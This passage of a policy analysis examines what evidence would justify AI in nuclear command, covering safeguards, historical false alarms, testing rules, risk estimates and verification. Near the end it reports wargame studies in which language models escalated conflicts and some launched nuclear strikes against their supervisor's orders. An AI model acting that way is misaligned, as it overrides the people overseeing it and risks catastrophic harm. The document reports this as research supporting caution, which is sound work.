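These are good scores, but they don't show that either indicator can predict individual crashes. A score of 0.883 is consistent with a threshold that flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, that threshold would produce about 2,500 false alarms for every crash it flags. The indicators are more useful for comparing two software versions over many miles, but someone still has to check that they work for automated cars, because the SHRP2 drivers were human.

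Neither indicator would have detected Waymo's school-bus fault, because a car can pass a stopped bus with a clear road ahead and a normal time-to-collision. Developers also need indicators tied to particular rules, such as illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses. NHTSA could have judged much sooner whether the fix had worked if it had known that rate for the months before and after November 2025.

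## Safety rules and tests in nuclear command today

Unlike a robotaxi fleet, nuclear command has almost no real events to learn from. Its safety depends mostly on safeguards designed in advance, exercises, and lessons from a few serious false alarms.

### Always and never

Measures that make nuclear weapons more certain to work when the president properly orders their use ("always") often weaken the protection against any other use ("never"). Suppose an officer who receives a proper order fails to carry it out one time in 100, because of injury, error or refusal. Suppose also that each officer has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to launch without an order.

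| Who can launch | Chance that a proper order fails | Yearly chance of a launch without an order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two officers, who must both act | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 million |
| Either of two officers | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Either of two pairs, with both officers in the pair acting | About 1 in 2,500 | About 1 in 50 million |

Requiring both officers to act makes an unauthorised launch far less likely but doubles the chance that a proper order fails. Letting either officer act has the opposite effect. Using two pairs instead of a single officer reduces both risks, if spare crews are available. This assumes that the officers' failures are independent, but a convincing forged order could fool every crew at once.

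Governments balance "always" and "never" differently. Britain's missile submarines can fire without a code from land, so an attack that destroyed London would not prevent them from firing. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. Both policies favour "always", but North Korea's is more dangerous because a false report of an attack on its leaders could set off the strike.

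### What each safeguard prevents

Two-person control means nobody works alone on a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Each person must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch American Minuteman missiles, two officers in an underground centre turn their keys together, and normally a second crew elsewhere must do the same. According to published accounts, a command from only one crew starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another crew cancels the command. This lets a lone surviving crew carry out a real order, but it somewhat weakens the protection against unauthorised launch.

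Coded locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the crew doesn't normally hold. They protect against thieves and rogue crews, but a crew that never receives the code can't carry out an authorized order. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the Air Force once set the missiles' launch codes to all zeros to avoid delay. The Air Force has denied it.

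Message authentication protects against forged or garbled orders. Crews receive launch orders as an emergency action message and compare its codes with sealed ones they keep in a safe. This check confirms who sent the order but does not show whether a false warning prompted it.

To guard against false warnings, the United States uses two types of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars detect the missile later in flight. If each type gave one serious false alarm a month, lasting ten minutes, and the alarms were independent, they would overlap only about once in 180 years. But waiting for the radars uses up part of the roughly 30 minutes that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. And if leaders required both types to detect an attack, one that either type missed would go unconfirmed.

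The American military calls the safety, security and control of its nuclear weapons "nuclear surety". The Pentagon's surety standards require measures to prevent accidental nuclear explosions and unauthorised or inadvertent launches, and to keep the weapons secure. The Air Force certifies the design of equipment before it is used with nuclear weapons and regularly inspects the units that operate it. A team independent of the developer also searches the code of critical software for any path to an accidental or unauthorised launch.

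This search works for code that people can read, but reviewers can't trace a neural network's weights to individual requirements, which is also a problem in aircraft certification. The numerical limits for warhead accidents don't cover warning or planning.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, later reported that data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alarm after about six minutes. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft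 had left without him. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software.

Early on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Duty officers called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's screens showed launches from submarines, and bomber crews had already started their engines.

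The cause was a failing cheap chip in a communications computer. NORAD tested its links by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to other digits. The messages lacked a standard error check that would have caught this. The fault returned three days later, while engineers were still trying to find it.

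A Senate investigation that year counted 147 false indications in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. That is about two a week, so the record includes many false alarms, though no real attacks.

The 1983 alarm is less well documented. Most of what outsiders know comes from the later recollections of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, and other Soviet officers. On 26 September, screens at a command centre near Moscow showed one American missile launch and then four more. A satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missiles. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches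 to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, cite the incident as an example of the danger of relying on immature or insufficiently tested warning systems.

Petrov had no authority to launch, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack. He also recognised the alarm as false partly because the attack it showed was implausible. A fault that displayed hundreds of missiles, as in 1979, would have given him less reason to doubt it.

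In both American cases the sensors were working, but the computers that processed or transmitted their data were faulty. Having two types of sensor would not have helped if officers had seen only the final display. The officers resolved the alarms because they could contact the sensor sites and NORAD directly. An AI system that merged all the sensor data into one assessment could prevent such checks if officers lost access to the separate sources.

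### How Strategic Command tests the system

Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a June 2020 instruction on nuclear weapons testing. His organisation, the Nautilus Institute, obtained a partly redacted copy from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, under freedom of information law. Most of the instruction concerns whether weapons will reach and destroy their targets. Planners calculate

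chance of arrival = chance of surviving until launch × weapon reliability × chance of getting through defences × chance of not hitting terrain on the way

They multiply this by the chance that a weapon that arrives will do the intended damage.

The instruction also requires an estimate of how reliably crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to release a weapon in time. These steps include decoding and authenticating the message and entering codes for the locks. Where feasible, flight tests run from an exercise order to the weapon's release. Otherwise, the armed services may test each phase separately.

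Twice a year, between flight tests, Minuteman crews practise a launch on their real equipment, turning their keys while the missiles stay in their silos. If each exercise counted as one trial, ten years without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the procedure fails less than about 14% of the time. The several missiles in each exercise share many of the same conditions, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

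Other exercises test the radio links between airborne command posts and missile silos. A link that works 99% of the time is graded fully satisfactory, and one that works less than 96% of the time is graded unacceptable. These grades don't directly show how reliable the whole system is. An order that had to pass through three links in a row, each working 99% of the time, would get through about 97% of the time, but it would almost always get through if it could take any of three separate routes. Hayes found no explanation in the instruction of how a drop in a link's grade changes the estimate for crews.

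The reliability of crews and their procedures isn't part of the arrival formula. In one of his examples, a missile has a reliability of 0.90, and crews have a 0.85 chance of receiving an order and acting on it:

0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

The planning figure would still be 0.90. Both numbers are hypothetical, because Strategic Command keeps the real ones secret. It also withheld the number of tests required, the confidence levels and how large a decline would cause concern. Each service chooses its own method of estimating crew reliability, subject to Strategic Command's approval, and these differences make the results harder to compare.

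Hayes's deeper objection is that peacetime results are a poor guide to war. He draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary. In a nuclear war, explosions would disrupt radio signals, aircraft would move out of range and generators would run out of fuel. Some links would fail and perhaps recover, so a single percentage would mean little. Crews might also have to improvise, but letting them bypass authentication in an exercise would weaken the controls that prevent unauthorised launches.

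General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that in 27 months he had never lost contact with the nuclear force. He added, "I really can't effectively explain that to you." By the formula for failure-free operation, 27 months without losing contact shows with 95% confidence only that such losses happen less than once every nine months. It also shows nothing about contact during an attack.

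Hayes makes a strong case that the published method can't establish how reliable the system would be in wartime. His argument that inflated figures make presidents more willing to use nuclear weapons is weaker, because he offers no direct evidence that presidents rely on the figures. He acknowledges that Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

For AI, the more important limitation is that the measures he describes mostly concern "always". They would show whether crews could carry out an order, but not how often a warning system misleads the people who give the order. An AI tool could improve the measured results by making orders travel faster, but also make a mistaken order more likely.

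### Which rules on AI bind, and which require tests

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests, and many need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Pentagon can change the directive, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Software that analyses missile warnings isn't a weapon, so it probably falls outside the directive.

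The Pentagon's DoD Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems in general, including how well people and AI work together. It could therefore apply to warning or planning software, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of false warnings.

Congress set out a policy on AI in nuclear command in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks on messages from commanders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The section is law, but it only states a policy and doesn't require anyone to run a test or prove compliance.

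The 2026 defence act, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. This requirement is not specific to nuclear command. The main nuclear provisions described in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* concern missiles, bombers and new weapons, not AI.

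International commitments are weaker. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and analysis. But Shanahan notes that the pledge doesn't mention AI. He also reports that a draft of a later American declaration on military AI contained the same commitment, but the final version didn't mention nuclear weapons.

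In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement addresses AI but isn't binding. Unlike the 2022 pledge, it doesn't cover the warnings and analysis that inform the decision.

The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command in December 2025, but most nuclear-armed states did not support it. Su and colleagues find that governments broadly agree that humans should stay in control, but have no shared definition of which actions this covers. In China, even the term NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) has a narrower meaning than in the United States, and refers mainly to software for technical command systems.

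Russia's nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but doesn't restrict AI in the systems used to advise him. India and Pakistan assign the decision to national command authorities headed by their prime ministers. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has no public policy on who may order their use.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it require a test? |
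|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | Yes, for autonomous weapons |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Yes, for the programmes it covers | Yes, but with no limit on false warnings |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | States national policy without a specific duty | No |
| 2026 defence act | Yes | Requires a general framework for assessing AI models |
| French, British and American pledge, 2022 | No | No |
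| American and Chinese statement, 2024 | No | No |
| UN resolution, 2025 | No | No |

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The United States may put such safeguards into law first. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence act that would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would also write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, add testing criteria and create a record of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's operational test office would test the systems against realistic adversaries, although this year's budget request would cut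 the office's funding by two-thirds.

The draft wouldn't ban AI from nuclear targeting, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated with the House on 8 December. A committee's draft can change in such negotiations, and none of it becomes law until both chambers pass the final bill and the president signs it.

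## What evidence AI in nuclear command would need

Even if Congress bans AI from launch decisions, the Pentagon will have to decide whether AI tools for warning, planning and maintenance are safe enough to use. Developers of driverless cars rely on evidence from road miles, simulation, proofs, trials of human supervisors and incident reports. Some evidence of these kinds is available in nuclear command too, but it is scarcest for the tools that could do the most harm.

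### Which methods carry over

AI in early warning could do two jobs that need very different evidence. Detecting a missile launch is the easier one to test, because space launches and missile tests provide hundreds of real examples a year, and governments usually find out afterwards what each one was. If a detector catches 300 launches in a row, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 launches of that kind.

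Judging whether a launch is part of an attack is harder than detecting it. Nobody has recordings of a nuclear missile attack, so developers must train and test AI on invented examples. Agahi warns that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to recognize a real threat.

Past alarms are a poor test of this judgement because all of them were false, so a program that always output "no attack" would have a perfect record. Testers also have to check that a tool for rejecting false alarms doesn't reject warnings of real missiles.

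Simulated attacks depend on guesses about an enemy's missiles, decoys, jamming and tactics. Carmakers can check a simulated manoeuvre against the same manoeuvre on a track, but nobody can stage a nuclear attack to check a simulated one. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. Simulation can still expose faults, but it can't provide a trustworthy failure rate because nobody knows how likely each simulated attack is.

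Mileage arguments assume a roughly constant failure rate. An adversary can make that assumption fail, because a rival's intelligence service, unlike road hazards such as bad weather, would deliberately search the software for weaknesses. If a warning tool misreads one input in a million, an adversary who finds that input can use it whenever they choose. Red teams, testers who play the attacker, can find such weaknesses, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist.

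Engineers could prove some narrow properties, for example that a planning tool cannot send messages to missile crews. They can't prove that a warning tool never mistakes something harmless for an attack, because nobody can define an attack in terms of sensor readings, just as nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

A run-time monitor also needs a safe state to fall back on. For a car, this is usually a controlled stop. In nuclear command, the equivalent after a doubtful warning is to wait, but leaders who expect to lose their missiles on the ground may not consider waiting safe. Herbert Lin therefore argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that any assessment of AI in nuclear command has to include the country's forces and plans. A country without vulnerable land-based missiles has less reason to launch on a warning, so a false warning is less dangerous.

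Car companies learn a lot from crashes, but nuclear commands have to learn from false alerts and near misses because even one accident would be unacceptable. Officials with security clearance can study these events, but outsiders mostly can't. NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). Insurance researchers could check Waymo's record against federal crash reports, so it is more convincing than the record of a warning system, which gets no such check.

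### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 per year. A good detector would catch it for certain, and gives only one false alarm a year. Then

share of alarms that are real = (1/10,000) / (1/10,000 + 1) = about 1 in 10,000

Even if the detector were wrong for only a few minutes a year, almost all its alarms could be false. For half its alarms to be real, it could give only one false alarm in 10,000 years. Showing that with 95% confidence from operating experience would take 30,000 years without a false alarm.

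An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of attack during one tense month is 1%, and the detector still averages one false alarm a year, an alarm that month would have about a one in nine chance of being real. It would probably be false, but leaders would find it much harder to dismiss.

Warning procedures can make a faulty sensor more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so one faulty sensor could have been enough to produce such a warning.

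Adding independent sensors would improve the reliability of alarms more than making the first detector somewhat more accurate. If a second, independent sensor always confirmed a real attack and wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, about 1 in 11 confirmed alarms in the calm-year example would be real. With a third independent sensor just as good, 99% of the alarms confirmed by both would be real.

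AI that combines every source could lose this advantage. Lin thinks such a system would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 false alarm for a real attack, because realistic exercise data look like attack data. But the result would depend on where the AI got its data. The satellite and radar sites had detected nothing, so software connected directly to them might have noticed the mismatch.

### A limit on accidental launches

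Saltini and Pan propose that governments start from a general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and turn it into a measurable one. Their example is to keep the risk of accidental launch under 1 in 10,000,000 per year. If all nine nuclear-armed states were at that limit, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1.1 million per year.

The idea comes from reactor regulation, where a regulator can set a required result and let the operator choose how to achieve it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains this with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device. Countries with very different command systems could accept the same limit, and it would cover failures of older equipment as well as of AI.

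Engineers could check a system against the limit with an event tree, which traces an initial failure through each safeguard. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| Step | Assumed rate | Tests without a failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI falsely reports an attack | 10 a year | None; staff can count false reports in operation |
| Automatic checks fail to reject the report | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
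| Operators fail to reject it | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Leaders order a launch | 1 in 100 | 300 |

10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per year

This is ten times the limit. Engineers could meet the limit by cutting false reports to one a year or by making one of the checks ten times better. Showing that the automatic checks had improved that much would take 30,000 tests without a failure, which a computer could run. Showing it for operators would take 3,000 tests without a failure, or three years of testing if 100 crews each faced ten planted alerts a year.

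Leaders are much harder to test. At one drill a month, 300 drills would take 25 years. Eight years of monthly drills without a wrong launch order would show only that a president's error rate was below about 3%, and the next president might react differently. Presidents also know when they are in a drill. If engineers did not count leaders' judgement as a safeguard, the estimated risk would rise to 1 in 10,000 per year.

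The multiplication also requires each rate to apply to reports that have already passed the earlier checks. This is the same condition that determines how much a human supervisor adds. The reports that fool the automatic checks will tend to be the most convincing ones. Suppose operators accept half of them, and leaders then order a launch one time in ten:

10 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/2,000 per year

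The risk is now 5,000 times the limit, yet every separate test could have gone well if testers had shown operators and leaders only ordinary false alerts. Testers would instead need reports that had already fooled the automatic checks. The system in this example produces one every hundred years, so red teams would have to create them.

### Published estimates of accidental nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false warning. They started from the American procedure, in which officers hold one conference to examine a possible attack, a second if another type of sensor supports the warning, and a third, with the president, if confidence is high. Each year from 1977 to 1983, officers held between 43 and 255 conferences of the first type and either none or two of the second. No American false alarm is known to have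 led to the third.

The researchers combined these counts with estimates of how often crises occur, how long leaders have to decide and how likely they are to launch. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges.

| Estimate or limit | Event | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, main case | Launch by the United States or Russia after a false warning | Median 0.9%, mean 2%; 90% range 0.02% to 7% |
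| Barrett and colleagues, if leaders would believe a warning only in a crisis | The same | Median 0.3%, mean 1%; 90% range 0.001% to 5% |
| Hellman | Failure of deterrence between the United States and Russia from any cause | About 1% |
| Saltini and Pan's proposed limit | Accidental launch | 0.00001% |

Barrett and colleagues call a launch by misled leaders "inadvertent" and a launch that no leader ordered "accidental". Saltini and Pan's limit also covers launches by misled leaders, so the comparison is reasonable. The median in the main case is 90,000 times the limit, and even the bottom of the range is 2,000 times the limit.

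About half the average risk in the main case came from crises, although the researchers' inputs imply that crises make up less than 0.2% of the time. A warning tool could therefore pass years of tests in calm conditions without ever being tested in the conditions that produced about half the risk.

We can't determine from history which estimate is right. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without such a war could rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 8%. Martin Hellman, an American engineer who studies nuclear risk, insists on stating the probability for a specific period, such as a year, and dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955. The chance of getting through the following 66 years without a nuclear war would be 52% at an annual risk of 1% and 94% at 0.1%, so the actual record would not be surprising at either level of risk.

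The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a president to consider an immediate nuclear response, in 1995, when Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket. For events that had never happened, they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first, then updated on the known cases. After a single case without a launch, this method gives an average launch probability of one in three, a figure that comes mostly from the starting assumption.

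### Are the numbers only guesses?

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary on the war in Ukraine, argues that analysts should not give probabilities of nuclear war, because nuclear use is too rare to calculate its frequency and nobody can settle which personal estimate is right. President John Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. The commentary recommends instead identifying the paths that lead to nuclear use and making them less likely.

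Baum (2018) pointed out in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* that decisions about disarmament and alert levels trade one risk against another, so quantitative analysis should arguably be central to them. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) set out the scenarios that a calculation would need to include in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, but they did not estimate the overall probability because that would take more analysis than could fit in one paper.

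Barrett and colleagues put more weight on ranges and trends than on exact values. In their main case, the median risk falls from 0.9% to 0.5% if one country credibly keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast, and to 0.3% if both do, because leaders would have more time to decide. It also falls to 0.5% if both countries keep their forces at lower alert half the time. These comparisons are more trustworthy than the totals because the same guesses affect both figures in each comparison.

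Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

The Brookings commentary rightly objects to using such a number as a pass mark. An agency could meet the 1 in 10,000,000 limit on paper by choosing optimistic figures for its operators and leaders, and nobody could prove it wrong. But an event tree still helps officials identify the most dangerous paths so they can try to block them. In the example above, it shows that testing operators on the most convincing false reports matters more than another round of tests on ordinary ones.

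### What the proposals would test

Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo, describes three kinds of test:

- how often a model invents false information, using data that resemble its actual task, some of which may be secret
- how operators use the model when they are tired, distracted or under pressure
- how the model and its operators respond to known attacks on AI systems

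These are sensible tests, and the second would measure the human part of the event tree. The memo doesn't set a pass mark. Under its plan, Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would carry out the assessments, so the command that wants to use a tool would help decide whether the tool was safe.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants fail-safe reviews, which are regular independent reviews of nuclear systems, to cover AI. Reviewers would have to assess whether systems still behave as designed and whether human judgement is still central when AI shapes the information people see. They would also have to look beyond nuclear command to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. These reviews would complement the memo's tests because independent reviewers could challenge Strategic Command's choice of test cases.

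The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, calls for a testing system designed for nuclear uses. The tests would cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation and changes in a model's performance over time, and would test people and AI together. Participants described current models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A general certificate for a model would therefore be weak evidence of how it would handle missile warnings.

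In the Firebreaks project, the Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are looking for specific safeguards. They plan to list policies and test them in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, they will then ask specialists whether the proposals would suit nuclear-armed states other than the United States. Tabletop exercises can reveal that a safeguard is unworkable or that officers would bypass it, but they are too few and too artificial to measure how often it would fail.

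### How much evidence each role needs

Lin lists six signs that a use of AI is less risky: mistakes do little harm, companies already use something similar, people have time to review the output, someone can check it against a known right answer, the rest of the system works without the AI, and there is an independent way to limit the damage if the AI fails. Lin says the signs can't be combined into one score, but that a use is more advisable the more of them it meets. Counting them could mislead, though, because a tool that recommends nuclear strikes might resemble commercial software and be easy to switch off, and still be far too dangerous.

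Applied to particular jobs, the signs suggest roughly this order, from the least demanding to the most:

| Role | Evidence needed | Can testers get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which parts will fail | Maintenance records, with ordinary inspections continuing | Yes |
| Drafting plans in peacetime | Trials in which planners look for planted errors, with time for full review | Mostly |
| Finding faulty sensors and false missile tracks | Real launches, planted faults and a long trial alongside the current system | Mostly, but not for a large attack |
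| Routing messages around damaged links | Proof that it can't create or alter orders, plus red-team attacks and tests on damaged networks | Partly |
| Judging whether a launch is an attack | Realistic attacks and harmless lookalikes, tried on crews under pressure | Only in simulation |
| Recommending a strike during a crisis | Right answers for crises that have never happened | No |

Even the first row carries some risk, since a cheap chip that failed in a communications computer caused the false alarms of June 1980. If AI wrongly advised technicians to delay replacing such a part, ordinary inspections would have to catch the mistake.

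For the last row, researchers can at least look for dangerous tendencies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played national decision-makers. All five models in a 2024 study escalated conflicts, and most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Today's models may behave differently, and a game differs from a real crisis. The results are still a good reason to demand strong evidence before using such models for strike advice. Good behaviour in the same games would not be strong enough evidence.

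An AI tool also has to stay in its approved role. Staff might start ranking targets with a program approved for sorting satellite images, just because it is already on their screens. The Federation of American Scientists calls this "function creep" and wants a new review, new tests and new permission before anyone uses a tool for a more dangerous job.

### The cases for using AI and for keeping it out

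Supporters of AI in early warning expect fewer false alarms and more time to think. Agahi suggests that software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and recognize odd readings from a broken sensor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) lists greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities. Lin adds that AI could help control access to weapons by checking identities and flagging for human review signs that a staff member may have become unreliable.

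In the event-tree example, cutting false reports from ten a year to one would bring the risk down to Saltini and Pan's limit if operators and leaders kept rejecting the same share of them. But a filter would probably remove the least convincing false reports first, so people would reject a smaller share of the rest and the risk would fall by less than tenfold.

Extra time could also be valuable. Barrett and colleagues found that decision time was one of the most important factors in their estimates. If AI shortened the analysis by three minutes, officers could use that time to telephone the radar sites, but leaders could also decide three minutes sooner. One participant in the Federation's meeting argued that delay can itself calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk.

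Shanahan writes that there may be no better case for applying the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. Under that principle, those who want to introduce a new risk must justify it first. A ban on AI launch decisions alone would have limited effect. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand that decision to a machine, and that the danger comes from arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

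Excluding AI makes sense for the last two roles in the table, judging attacks and preparing strike options. People already do both without AI, and nobody can collect the evidence that would justify relying on it. The case for exclusion is weakest for detecting faulty sensors, because testers can measure the benefit and operators can keep the original data in view. Saltini and Pan object to blanket exclusions because they may create a false sense of security without reducing the risk to any known level. This concern is reasonable, since leaders would still read intelligence reports that analysts had written with AI.

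### Whether rival states could verify limits

Nuclear treaties have relied on things that inspectors can see or measure. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nothing comparable exists for AI, and that no current method can verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

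Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", even with very intrusive inspections. Satellites can see missile silos but not software, and a state could disguise what its code does. It could also install a different version after the inspectors left. Letting a rival examine the real software would be dangerous, because the rival could look for inputs that fool the system. The treaty banning biological weapons faces a similar problem with technology that has both civilian and military uses, and its members have never agreed on a formal verification system.

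Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that countries use to develop military AI, if research shows that computing power is closely related to risk. This might help with the largest models but would probably miss many nuclear uses. A network that classifies missile tracks can be small, and a state could adapt a large model that a company trained for civilian customers.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) argues for doing the technical work on verification now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for regular reports on how nuclear forces use AI and for independent audits. Neither proposal would let one state confirm what software another was running, but they could help governments agree on terms and compare ways of testing.

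Countries can also reduce the danger without inspecting any software. A false warning is less likely to lead to war if leaders have more time and their forces could survive an attack. Barrett and colleagues see some potential for verifying where missile submarines are, although the methods need more work. Lin notes that a government can restrict risky uses of AI in its own forces even if its rivals do not. It has a strong reason to do so, because a country it attacked on a false warning would probably strike back.
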